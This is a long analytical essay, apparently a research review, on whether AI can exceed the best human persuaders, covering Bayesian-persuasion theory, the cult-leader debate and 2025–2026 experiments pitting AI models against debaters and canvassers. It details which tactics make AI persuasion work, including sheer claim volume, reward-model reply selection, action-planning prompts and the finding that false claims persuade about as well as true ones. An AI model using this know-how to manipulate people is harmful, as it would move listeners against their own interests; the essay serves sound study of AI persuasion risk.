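Kamenica and Gentzkow rule out payments and anything else that changes what the listener stands to gain. This fits a definition of persuasion that excludes bribery and threats. But their model also keeps the listener's values fixed, even though talk can change them.

In the model, a change of values moves the threshold. If the judge who needs 90% comes to think that a wrongful acquittal is just as bad as a wrongful conviction, the threshold falls to 50% and the ceiling rises from 33% to 60%, without anyone producing evidence. If the judge comes to think that letting a guilty person go is two and a half times as bad as convicting an innocent one, the threshold falls below 30%, and the judge convicts everybody without an investigation. The theorem doesn't limit how far talk can move the threshold *t*, which is why the commenters' strongest reply is the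 one about incoherent preferences. A person whose preferences run in a circle has no stable threshold from which to calculate a ceiling. This doesn't show that a persuader can move anyone's values very far, and most people have kept their main values despite a great deal of advertising.

Limited attention usually lowers the limit on persuasion. If the judge misses the prosecutor's report half the time, and acquits whenever that happens, the 60% bound falls to 30%. A persuader who is good at holding attention can recover some of this loss, but can't exceed 60%. Missing only part of the message is more dangerous, because someone who remembers a claim but forgets that an advertiser made it has lost the information they needed to discount it.

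### Listeners who start from different beliefs

The bound of *p/t* is the listener's estimate of how often they will act. It matches the real frequency only if their starting belief is accurate. Suppose the judge starts at 30%, but 80% of the defendants are guilty. The best investigation still incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent, so the judge convicts 89% of the time. If only 5% are guilty, the judge convicts 46% of the time. A persuader who is right about something the public wrongly doubts can therefore succeed much more often than the public would guess.

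Alonso and Câmara worked out the general theory of persuasion between people with different starting beliefs in 2016, and Kobayashi builds on their method. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) prove a related result in *Information Validates the Prior*. If Anne and Bob disagree and both update correctly, each expects new evidence to bring the other closer, on average, to their own view. In a simple case, Anne estimates a quantity at 80, Bob estimates it at 30, and the evidence will count for half of each person's new estimate. Anne expects Bob to end at 55, while Bob expects to stay at 30 and Anne to come down to 55. At least one of these expectations will be wrong, which may be part of why people who feel sure of their case overestimate how persuasive it will be.

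The result holds only under certain conditions on the evidence and the starting beliefs. *Change my view*, a philosophy paper, stresses that people hold many connected beliefs, including beliefs about which sources to trust. Two rational people can therefore disagree more after seeing the same evidence. If one thinks a newspaper is honest and the other thinks it usually prints the opposite of the truth, its endorsement will move them in opposite directions. A persuader who uses that newspaper can do little to convince the second reader, however good the article is.

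### Informing and manipulating

The theorem proves the central steps of the ceiling reply for a listener who updates correctly and knows how the persuader chose the evidence. Each pair of audience and issue has a ceiling, often well below 100%, that no amount of skill can raise. The theorem applies to one listener at a time, so listeners who care what the others do need a different analysis. It does not show how close human persuaders already are to the ceiling, and it does not affect the matching reading.

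This ideal listener also can't lose by listening, on average, because they could always ignore what they hear. The judge in the original example decides 70 of 100 cases correctly, whether there is no investigation or the one that best serves the prosecutor. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) extends the guarantee to listeners with one simple kind of bias. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms real people, limited rationality may be the reason. A system that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests, as OpenAI's old Critical level required, would therefore have to work mainly through listeners' mistakes or by changing what they want.

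A different model leads to much the same division. In *Causal Persuasion* (2026), a persuader wants someone to believe that two things go together only because of a common cause, when in fact one affects the other. The persuader can't convince a sophisticated listener of this, but can sometimes convince a naive one by finding a real flaw somewhere in the listener's picture of the world and using it to discredit the rest.

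Real listeners probably don't update their beliefs as the theorem assumes. Over many issues, the average belief of people who update correctly shouldn't shift towards whichever side is arguing, but in the experiments on policy stances, average agreement did. This doesn't cleanly show that the listeners updated incorrectly, because agreement with a policy is not exactly a probability, and they may not have known how good the arguments were. But it means that nobody can calculate the limits on persuasion for those pairs of audience and issue from a formula.

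The theorem therefore limits informing much more firmly than manipulating. Once a listener makes mistakes, the limit might rise a little, as it does for the stubborn listener, or disappear, as it does for the listener who counts copies as separate tests. It disappears only if that listener never realizes they are copies, however many arrive. Real people get bored, leave the conversation or start to wonder who is funding the messages, and only experiments can show how far a persuader gets before that happens.

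## Whether the best human persuaders are already at the limit

A system can satisfy the exceeding reading only if the best human persuaders are still below the ceiling for nearly every pair of audience and issue. No formula gives that ceiling for real listeners, so for years people used famous examples to argue about how much room for improvement remained. Better evidence became available in 2026.

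### Cult leaders and absolute zero

The blogger nostalgebraist could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but thought it far from clear that anyone could be better at creating cults than the best cult leaders in history. Nostalgebraist doubted that there could be a "super-Hubbard", whose cult would attract even people who normally avoid cults. A reader later copied the passage and a reply by the blogger Scott Alexander into the comments under *AI 92 behind the curve*, a 2024 post by Mowshowitz.

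Nostalgebraist doubted both that a persuader could beat Hubbard and that one could create a cult that everybody joins. A persuader who recruited twice as many people as Hubbard from the same audiences would have done the first, as the exceeding reading requires, without coming anywhere near the second.

Alexander replied that the burden of proof lies with anyone who thinks something can't go beyond the most extreme level yet observed. Socrates might have supposed that the temperature could never fall below about 40°F, since it rarely got colder than that in Athens. Scientists later established through careful experiments and theory that the actual limit, absolute zero, is about −460°F. Nobody has a comparable theory that puts the limit of manipulation at Hubbard's level, so Alexander assumed by default that the limit is higher.

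This is a good reason not to treat Hubbard as the ceiling, but it gives little indication of how much higher the ceiling is. A great many people have tried to found religions, win elections and sell things, whereas nobody in ancient Athens was trying to make the weather colder. A record that has survived so much effort is more likely to be near the limit than one set by the weather.

Alexander also denied that Hubbard holds the human record, arguing that people stop using the words "cult leader" for anyone who does much better. He put Hitler one level above Hubbard, for going from a party of 55 members to the dictatorship of Germany in little more than a decade. He put Muhammad above Hitler, for starting with family and friends and ruling Arabia by the time he died. Alexander thought the level to worry about was the one above Muhammad's.

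Alexander was ranking movements, though, and most members of a large movement never meet its founder. Small differences in persuasiveness can also produce large differences in size. After nine rounds of recruitment, a movement has about 1,000 members if every recruit brings in two more people, and nearly 30,000 if every recruit brings in three. Armies and police helped these movements too, so their size reflects force as well as persuasion. Alexander cites an estimate that 90% of Germans approved of Hitler even during the war. It is doubtful that anyone could measure approval reliably in a police state, but if the estimate is right, a better persuader could have raised approval by at most 10 percentage points.

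### The right person at the right moment

Doubters, including the person who proposed the five-level scale of persuasion, usually answer such examples by saying that the great persuaders were lucky in their timing. Carl Jung described Hitler as a mouthpiece for the collective unconscious, which would mean that Germans already badly wanted such a leader and would have found another. Steve Jobs was famous for making people believe whatever he said, but the effect didn't extend far beyond selling computers and phones. Rasputin's hold over the last Tsar and Tsarina of Russia depended largely on their belief that he could heal their haemophiliac son, and stronger-willed people who saw what was happening murdered him.

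If this is right, Alexander's ranking partly measures how desperate the audiences were. Rasputin had an enormous effect in one extremely narrow audience–issue pair, which is no evidence that he could have persuaded anyone else.

But the explanation doesn't help nostalgebraist much either. If Hitler succeeded mainly because of the state of Germany, he may not have been an exceptionally skilled persuader, in which case his results don't show how much a more skilled one could achieve. To show that there was no room for improvement, a doubter would need to show that a better persuader in Hitler's place would have done no better, and we have no way to test that.

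One LessWrong commenter offers a different reason to think humans are near the limit. For a very long time, people who could win others over had more surviving children, so evolution has shaped the human mind for persuasion much more than for mathematics. The commenter therefore expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics long before persuasion, though the good arguments that language models already write made them less sure. Evolution presumably also made people better at resisting persuasion, which keeps effects small without bringing persuaders closer to the limit. It also acted on people talking face to face in small groups, so it could not have selected for skill at written persuasion.

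### The case for headroom

Mowshowitz's 2024 post describes a frustrating conversation at a conference with people who took the prospect of very advanced AI seriously but thought humans were already at or close to the limit of persuasion, or at least of persuading people against their own interests. Mowshowitz found this absurd, arguing that an AI could become a "persuasion monster". It could start by imitating the best human persuaders, then add extensive knowledge, unlimited time to think, a correct reading of every signal the listener gives, and freedom from stupid or emotional mistakes. It could also use Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs, to test many possible continuations of the conversation on simulated listeners before choosing what to write.

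This is a convincing list of human shortcomings, but it doesn't include estimates of how many percentage points each one takes off a persuader's results. An expert persuader who loses their temper once a year would gain almost nothing from perfect calm. Tree search could help a great deal, but only if the simulated listeners react like the real one. Otherwise it will pick the wrong words. Mowshowitz acknowledges that it is unclear how soon this advantage would show up compared with other AI abilities.

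### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues measured some of this in four experiments, published in June 2026 and revised that November, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody told the listeners whether their partner was a person or a machine.

The researchers tried hard to find good human opponents for the AI. They began with 132 ordinary people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. To find better amateurs, they ran a four-round knockout tournament among 1,154 Prolific workers and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI. The 56 elite debaters had competed for nine years on average, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy stances by voting for those they expected to argue best, and the researchers paid them for about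 eight hours of preparation each. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers, and earned £140 an hour. The best performers in every group except the ordinary people could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
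| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last lead comes from the second experiment alone, where AI did slightly better than its overall average, so that row doesn't add up like the others.)

AI was ahead by 3.0 to 9.6 points on all ten stances, which included keeping the monarchy and raising the pension age. The researchers also split the listeners by 14 characteristics, such as their politics and how much they knew about the issue, and AI had a statistically clear lead in all but a few of the 49 subgroups. Its lead was more than twice as large among listeners who were initially cool towards the stance as among those who were already fairly warm. Some of that difference probably comes from the questionnaire's scale, which leaves warmer listeners less room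 to rise.

Some individuals could be far more persuasive than the average person, so the researchers estimated each person's effect separately. They made 318 estimates for 275 people, counting the coached debaters twice. None was higher than AI's average. The highest, for a coached debater, was about 10 points, while AI averaged about 14 in the same experiments. The researchers had adjusted extreme scores towards the group's average to allow for luck. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were above AI's average by a nominally significant margin, but chance would have produced about 16 such results if everyone had been exactly as good as AI.

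The people within each group also differed surprisingly little. The typical spread was about 0.7 points around the group's average, and the researchers could detect no real differences in ability among the debaters. But the debaters' 8.3 points was not the ceiling, because AI scored higher with the same kinds of listener, on the same stances, in the same chat window. Without the AI results, the narrow spread would have looked like good evidence for a ceiling, since talented, motivated people may all perform at about the same level because no one can do better, as with adults playing tic-tac-toe.

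### Typing speed

The second experiment gives a fairly good idea of what limited the debaters. Before it, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. In board games, people have improved after studying machines that beat them. The debaters started writing more like the AI, with messages 19% longer and 54% more factual claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which may have been chance.

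The researchers also slowed the AI down. An elite debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while an unrestricted AI wrote 294 words and answered almost immediately. For the slowed version, they delayed each reply by about 92 seconds and aimed for an average of 51 words. The models didn't follow instructions about length exactly, so the researchers reset the target every day. If *E* is the average they wanted, *M* the average so far, and *p* the share of conversations already collected, the new target was

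*target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)*

For example, if the first 40% of conversations had averaged 60 words per message, the target for the rest would have been 45. So the lengths matched over the whole experiment, though not necessarily in each conversation.

The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points in either direction. Slowing the AI had lowered its result by 4.2 points.

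Doubters who thought that humans were at the limit were wrong, at least for fifteen minutes of typing. But the result is also a problem for the other side, because the slowed AI still had most of the advantages on Mowshowitz's list that a current model can have. It knew more than any debater about ten subjects at once, and it never got tired or annoyed. If those advantages mattered much in a 51-word message, the slowed AI should have won. A future model might win at human speed by choosing its words better, but these models showed no sign of doing so.

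### How much more information could add

Hackenburg and colleagues think that AI won by getting more information into each conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier paper of theirs, tested 19 models on 707 political issues and found that conversations with more checkable factual claims changed more minds. In the contest with the debaters, the researchers used a program to pick out the claims in each conversation and check them by searching the web. Unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. The debaters' 54% increase amounted to 1.6 claims, so they had started with about three.

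The listeners' ratings fit this explanation. When the researchers slowed the AI, listeners' ratings of its arguments' strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much, and they found the slowed AI more human.

Across the different groups of humans and AI systems, the persuasive effect rises roughly in a straight line with the *logarithm* of the number of claims:

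*persuasive effect = a + b × log(number of claims)*

On such a line, going from 3 claims to 6 helps as much as going from 30 to 60. Going from the debaters' 3 claims to AI's 37 takes about 3.6 doublings. AI's lead over the uncoached debaters was between 4.6 and 6 points, depending on the experiments included, so each doubling added roughly a point and a half.

The line fits well, accounting for 89% of the variation between groups. It has no plateau, but no logarithmic curve does, and nobody knows how far the line continues beyond the tested range. Even if it continued forever, the returns would soon be poor. At 1.5 points per doubling, another 10 points would take nearly seven more doublings, or about 3,700 claims in the same 14-minute conversation, which is more than four a second.

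The listener's reading speed would stop this much earlier. Most people need about seven minutes to read six replies of 294 words, nearly 1,800 words in total, and they also need time to answer. A system could make its messages denser or choose its facts more carefully, but a person with fifteen minutes couldn't read many times more text. If AI's advantage comes mainly from the quantity of information it provides, present systems may have already achieved much of the improvement possible in this kind of conversation.

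The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. The slowed AI should have lost about two and a half points by going from 37 claims to 12, but it lost over four. The coached debaters tied with it while making fewer than five claims per conversation. Either something besides the claims made the debaters persuasive, or fitting 12 claims into short messages left the AI no room to explain why any of them mattered. Slowing the AI changed message length, delay and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

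A bigger model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 720 messages by 24 models of very different sizes and found that each further increase in size added less. This curve also flattens, though it differs from the one for claims because each person read only one message and the model couldn't persuade them further by saying more.

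The claims don't have to be true to persuade, since inaccurate ones were associated with about as much change of mind as accurate ones. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. False claims have a lower ceiling only when listeners give them extra scrutiny, and these listeners hardly did. A persuader who is willing to make things up can therefore always find more to say, even when most of the facts favor the other side.

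### Talking instead of typing

If AI wins by volume, its lead should depend on the channel. The debaters were writing about 34 words a minute, and people talk at about 150. Speaking aloud would have let them say roughly four times as much in the same time. If the number of claims rose in proportion, two doublings would be worth about three points, which is most of their deficit. An AI with a voice would gain nothing similar, because it would have to slow down to a speed at which people can listen. (It could of course keep talking for longer than a person could.)

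Nobody has run this experiment, and the estimate relies on the fitted line more than is justified. People may also be more persuasive face to face for other reasons, such as rapport. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that this matters as much as one might expect. They point to studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and in which patient, non-judgmental listening did not make a video conversation more persuasive.

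The chat platform also slowed the humans down. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out text written by AI, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A debater who could paste from a file of prepared paragraphs, as a campaign office would probably do, might have come closer to matching the AI. Even a debater who made only three claims every 14 minutes could eventually match the AI's 37, but it would take nearly three hours, and the listener would have to stay that long.

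### When agreeing has a price

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a narrower prediction than nostalgebraist's, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The first three experiments don't test this, because telling a researcher that you now see the monarchy more favorably isn't against your interests.

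The fourth, the donation experiment, comes a little closer, because saying yes cost the listeners money. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the AI to focus on what a donation achieves. The AI increased donations over the control group by roughly three times as much as the canvassers did. Listeners also rated it higher on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, including six that nobody had told it to use.

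This contradicts the idea that AI can shift opinions but can't get people to do anything. But it isn't a good test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because the most anyone could lose was a pound they had just received, and many people are glad to give to a children's charity. A fair test would need to persuade people to do something that leaves them worse off by their own standards, such as signing a bad loan. Ethics committees are reluctant to approve that, so the prediction could go unrefuted for a long time even if it is wrong.

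The canvassers were also used to asking people in person, where it is embarrassing to say no. Typing to anonymous strangers instead took away most of that pressure.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026 the researchers invited their listeners back. After a median of ten months, about 85% of AI's effect in the first two experiments had disappeared, and the humans' effects had faded substantially too. In the donation experiment, the researchers gave people a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months and found that the earlier persuasion had no detectable effect on how much they donated. The researchers had preregistered the experiments but not the follow-up.

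An advantage that matters on the day of a vote or a purchase may almost disappear within a year. If the debaters' effect shrank in the same proportion as AI's, the lead of 4.6 points would now be about 0.7. There may be little room to produce larger lasting changes of mind, or a single short conversation may be the wrong way to produce them. Hubbard and the other leaders in Alexander's ranking kept their followers among other followers for years. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test repeated conversations.

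### Beating the average debater and beating the right one

These experiments didn't identify the best human persuader for each combination of subject and listener. No individual had as high an average as the AI, but someone with a mediocre average can still be unbeatable on one subject with one kind of listener.

The data include too few conversations to identify such people. The 56 debaters had 1,030 conversations before coaching, or about 18 each. That averages fewer than two per debater on each of the ten issues, and dividing the listeners by type would leave even fewer.

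A little hidden variation would be enough to change the result. Suppose each debater's effect varies from pair to pair, in a bell curve around 8.3 points with a standard deviation of 2. In a typical pair, the best of 56 debaters would be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, at 12.9 points, which is level with AI. The small spread between the debaters' overall averages doesn't rule this out, because strong and weak pairs would mostly cancel out within each debater's average.

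There is a decent argument that the variation was smaller than that. In an anonymous text chat, debaters can't use their accent, age, reputation or the fact that they went to the listener's school, so being well matched to the listener helps less. And if the volume of information is what counts, a good match doesn't help, because it doesn't make a debater type faster. AI would probably have beaten most best-matched humans in anonymous text chat. But that is a guess based on the mechanism, and it is weaker for settings where humans can use those advantages.

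The listeners had also signed up for paid research and agreed to a conversation, and getting someone to agree to talk is often the hardest part of real persuasion. The human persuaders were strangers to them. Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, and that a persuader's standing might matter more in negotiations and courtrooms. They didn't test negotiators, leading politicians or the listeners' friends. The five-level scale's author remarks that their mother can get them to send flowers on Mother's Day and that Claude can't. For many of the things people ask of one another, the best-matched human is someone with that kind of relationship to the listener, so a system would have to outperform that person rather than a debating champion.

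## What is gained by having every method of persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed AI to provide information, and it beat the elite debaters using that single method with every listener and on every stance. The aggregation argument depends on the assumption that different people respond to different methods, so that a system with all of them would do much better than a system with one. Researchers can measure the difference.

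### The gain from matching

Write *E(m, a)* for the persuasive effect of method *m* on audience *a*, with the issue held fixed. The gain from matching is

*G = average over audiences of (the largest E(m, a) for any method) − the largest average E(m, a) for any single method*

The first term is the result of using the best method on each audience. The second is the result of using the single method with the best average on every audience. For the lawyer, the preacher and the fundraiser, *G* was 11 − 7 = 4 points. *G* is never negative, because a persuader with every method can always use the same one on everyone.

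*G* can be small even when some people are far more gullible than others and some methods work far better than others. If the methods rank in the same order for every listener, the same one is always best, so matching the method to the listener gains nothing and *G* is zero.

Experiments can also show a gain from matching methods to audiences when none exists. Suppose eight methods each move all ten audiences by exactly 8 points, and each of the 80 estimates has a standard error of 2 points. Through luck alone, the highest of the eight estimates for each audience will be too high by an average of 1.42 standard errors, or about 2.8 points. Averaging over the ten audiences cancels much of the luck, so the estimate for the method that looks best overall is only about 0.9 points too high on average. The researchers would report a gain of nearly two points from matching when the true gain is zero.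 They can avoid this by choosing each audience's method with one group of people and measuring its effect on another, since luck in the first group doesn't carry over to the second.

### What personal data adds to a conversation

The largest body of evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion* (*Science*, 2025). In its three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed a political issue with an AI. The researchers tested three ways of personalising the AI's replies. The simplest was to give the model the listener's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. The second was to train models on past conversations, about half of which came with those details and nine others, such as age, education and party. The third used a reward model, a second AI trained to predict how far a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, it scored at least a dozen possible replies, with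 or without the personal details, and the system sent the highest-scoring one.

Overall, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5, an improvement of 5%. Hackenburg and colleagues put the margin of error at about 0.2 points either way. No single method in any of the experiments added as much as one point.

This is the value of having a file on the listener before the conversation starts. It excludes what the AI learns during the conversation, because the models without a file could still read and respond to what people typed. A conversation moved people further than a 200-word message by the same model, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. Some of that difference may come from adapting to the listener, but a conversation can also include more facts.

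The researchers also gave the model one of eight instructions, chosen at random for each conversation. The table compares each instruction with simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

| Instruction | Difference from the basic instruction (points) |
|---|---|
| Provide facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Use any or none of the other strategies | +1.37 |
| Argue as politicians do in UK parliamentary debates | +1.26 |
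| Show that other people agree | +0.04 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 |
| Appeal to the listener's own moral values | −0.78 |
| Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.53 |

The second row is a small version of the aggregation argument. The model had a description of every strategy and could use any of them, yet it did 0.9 points worse than a model that only provided information. A perfect chooser would have used information on everyone for whom nothing else worked better, so *G* can't be negative, and the model must have chosen badly. In the last experiment, models with the free choice made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 22 for models told to use information, so the other techniques probably took the place of facts.

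The order was different in the first round of the first experiment, which covered only ten issues. The debating style came first at +1.97 and information second at +1.41, though a gap that size could be chance.

Training mattered more than personal data did. The reward model added 2.3 points to the open-source models' 7.3, and it made a small open-source model about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. It added only 0.6 points to commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. Training models to imitate some 9,000 successful conversations had no reliable effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training, were 3.5 points apart. By comparison, the researchers estimate that building a model with ten times the computing power would add 1.6 points.

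The reward model also does a kind of matching, because it scores each reply based on the conversation so far. But it selected only among replies written under the same instruction, so it could never switch from facts to stories for a listener who would have preferred them. Hackenburg and colleagues think a reward model that could select across instructions would probably do better.

They also estimated the effect of the best combination of model, training, instruction and personal data. To avoid selecting conversations that had done well by luck, they used a statistical model to predict which would be the most persuasive, without using those conversations' own results, and then measured the top 500. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. But GPT-4.5 with the information instruction averaged 15.5 in the final experiment, so choosing the best of everything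 was hardly better than using one good model with one method.

### Why other studies find larger gains

Matching messages to people seemed more powerful in earlier research. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to suit particular personalities and political outlooks. People rated political appeals that fitted their ideology as more persuasive, and they were willing to give more money to the politician. For each standard deviation that a person was more liberal, they were willing to give about $2 more out of $100 to a politician with a liberal message than to one with a conservative message.

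These experiments compare a message that fits its audience with one that doesn't, while *G* compares a message that fits with the best single message for everyone. Suppose a liberal appeal moves liberals by 6 points and conservatives by 2, a conservative appeal does the reverse, and a plain appeal moves both by 6. The fitting message beats the wrong one by 4 points, but a campaign that sent everyone the plain message would do as well as one that matched its messages to each group.

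Simchon and colleagues (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, estimated that replacing a typical mismatch between an ad and a viewer's personality with a perfect match would push an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000 past the midpoint of a scale of how persuasive the ad seemed. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that matched ads kept their advantage despite a pop-up warning. But a rating of how persuasive an ad seems is weaker evidence than a change of opinion. Campaigns could also improve by choosing ads better. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that campaigners are bad at judging how an ad will affect people unlike themselves, and so probably lose a lot of persuasive effect when they choose which ads to run.

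When researchers compare tailored messages with a good untailored one, the gain from tailoring often disappears. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages tailored to the recipient's real characteristics, to false ones, or to nobody. The accurately tailored messages moved people by 4.83 points and the untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that may have been due to chance. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a single generic one.

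*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes how a comparison group mattered in research by Lin and colleagues. In their first three experiments, chatbots tailored their answers to listeners' political preferences, and a later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. In the fourth, they included listeners who got untailored answers and found no significant difference between the two groups.

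Tailoring can even make a chatbot less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people to decide on a flood-protection budget for an invented city, then had a chatbot argue against the experts' advice. The arguments were always the same, but a version of the chatbot that explained them through the listener's work or hobbies was less persuasive than the plain version. The tailored chatbot announced that it was basing its explanation on the person's background, and a subtler version might have done better.

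Guessing wrong about the listener can also make a message less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested charity appeals in two studies. Personalised messages raised more than generic ones in only one study, while messages tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both. A persuader who is unsure what kind of person is listening may therefore do better with a generic message.

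The best evidence that matching can help a great deal comes from a study of video ads. In 2022 Ben Tappin and colleagues showed more than 23,000 Americans various ads about an immigration bill and universal basic income, and used the results to work out which ad suited whom. They then tested their choices on over 5,000 new people. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* reports that choosing ads by a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the ad that did best in the first round. That is more than the 57% gained by even the invented specialists. But using up to four characteristics was no better than using one, the gain differed considerably between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment with a different kind of campaign.

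This is the right comparison, and it avoids the problem of lucky results. The gain may be 70% for ads but only 5% for conversations because an ad makes one or two arguments and fails if they are the wrong ones for the viewer. A chatbot can make twenty, so it doesn't need to know in advance which of them a listener will care about. If this explanation is correct, matching is most valuable to persuaders who can make only a few arguments.

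Some other results fit this pattern. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* (2023) estimated the energy use of the light bulbs people would choose after reading a short message. Matching messages to people on twenty characteristics would cut average energy use by about 2% compared with sending everyone the best single message, from 1.88 to 1.84 on the paper's scale. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports a similar advantage for tailoring short replies to hostile posts online.

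A very small experiment hints at a bigger gain from reacting to the listener's body. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, put virtual-reality headsets on 24 people and had GPT-4 Turbo argue against their opinions in replies of at most two sentences. In about half of the conversations, the chatbot also received readings of their heart rate and pupil size. People moved towards its view in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and 12 of 46 without. The average difference between the two groups of conversations was 0.57 on a seven-point scale, about a tenth of the range, though the true figure could be close to zero or twice as large. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the readings, and that more assertive style might have worked just as well without them.

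Longer acquaintance might make personal data more useful, but there is little evidence either way. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. How close people felt to it and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated conversations than on whether it knew anything about them. However, the study didn't test persuasion and lasted only five days.

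### Every strategy in one conversation

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that come closest to directly testing the aggregation argument. AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as voting reform and the treatment of pigs. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate page and agreed to receive updates from the campaign.

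The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people for each and 2,000 in a control group. One, called implementation intentions, had the model help the listener plan when, where and how they would act. Another led the listener from agreeing with general values to making an explicit pledge. Five others used emotion, the listener's self-image, the regret they might feel if they did nothing, facts about the issue, or evidence that signing makes a difference. The eighth gave the model all seven and let it choose.

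All eight strategies increased the share of people who signed. The combined strategy raised it by 23.7 percentage points, planning by 21.2 and pledges by 20.6. Providing facts about the issue had the smallest effect, at 16.2 points.

Having every strategy was therefore 2.5 points better than having only the best one, and about 4.6 points better than having an average one. With 1,000 people per strategy, a difference of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance. But the best of seven noisy results probably overestimates that strategy's effect a little, so the combined strategy's true advantage over it may be somewhat larger.

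It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing a technique to suit each person. Participants later rated how strongly they had felt the effect of each technique, and those who met the combined strategy rated nearly all of them highly. So the model seems to have used many techniques on each person instead of picking the right one, and *G* measures only the value of picking. Using several methods on the same listener can in principle beat the best single method for that listener, as the exceeding reading requires, but here combining and choosing together produced only a small improvement.

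The eight strategies also produced surprisingly similar results. Most of the effect must come from something they share, perhaps just a few minutes of friendly conversation about a good cause. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the hardest part of getting people to act is getting them to have the conversation at all.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

The same experiments also measured opinions, and the strategies that changed opinions most did not reliably produce more signatures. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

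The correlation of 0.18 is weak evidence that the effects on opinions and on signing are unrelated, because with only eight strategies it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The information strategy provides better evidence, since it was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures. Across conditions, how much people said they had learned was also closely correlated with how much their opinions changed (0.87 and 0.85), but had no detectable relationship with signing.

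The two effects also occurred in different people. Opinions moved mostly among those who didn't already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from supporters, who already agreed and so needed prompting more than reasons.

Persuasion skills may therefore divide by goal more than by audience. Suppose a campaign has learned from opinion research that facts work best, and uses them to collect signatures. Switching from facts to planning would raise its result from 16.2 points to 21.2, an improvement of about 30%, compared with the 5% that personal data added to changes of opinion. The switch requires no insight into the listener, because a persuader always knows whether it wants agreement or a signature. But a human campaign manager who has read the research can make the same switch, so matching the method to the goal is useful without being superhuman.

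### A dilemma for the aggregation argument

The aggregation argument has a problem whether *G* is small or large. If matching matters little, one skill produces most of the persuasive effect and adding the others gains little. A full collection is valuable when matching matters a great deal, but the system has to acquire each skill and recognise when to use it.

Believers could still defend their view if *G* were small. They would lose the argument from many skills, but they could make a simpler one. If the same method works best on nearly everybody, a system that is better at that method than any human will win nearly everywhere. A small *G* would also make it more likely that AI's lead over the average debater holds against the debater best matched to the listener, because a good match gives little advantage if listeners hardly differ in what persuades them.

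Doubters also have to give up the claim that persuasion splits into a great many unrelated skills. They can still say that adding skills won't make a system much more persuasive. Any further improvement has to come from using its main method better, and for a chatbot that provides information, how fast people can read soon limits that improvement.

However, the evidence for a small *G* covers only methods a chatbot can use in a text window with a stranger. The methods of a priest or a bank manager depend partly on their relationship to the listener, which none of these experiments varied.

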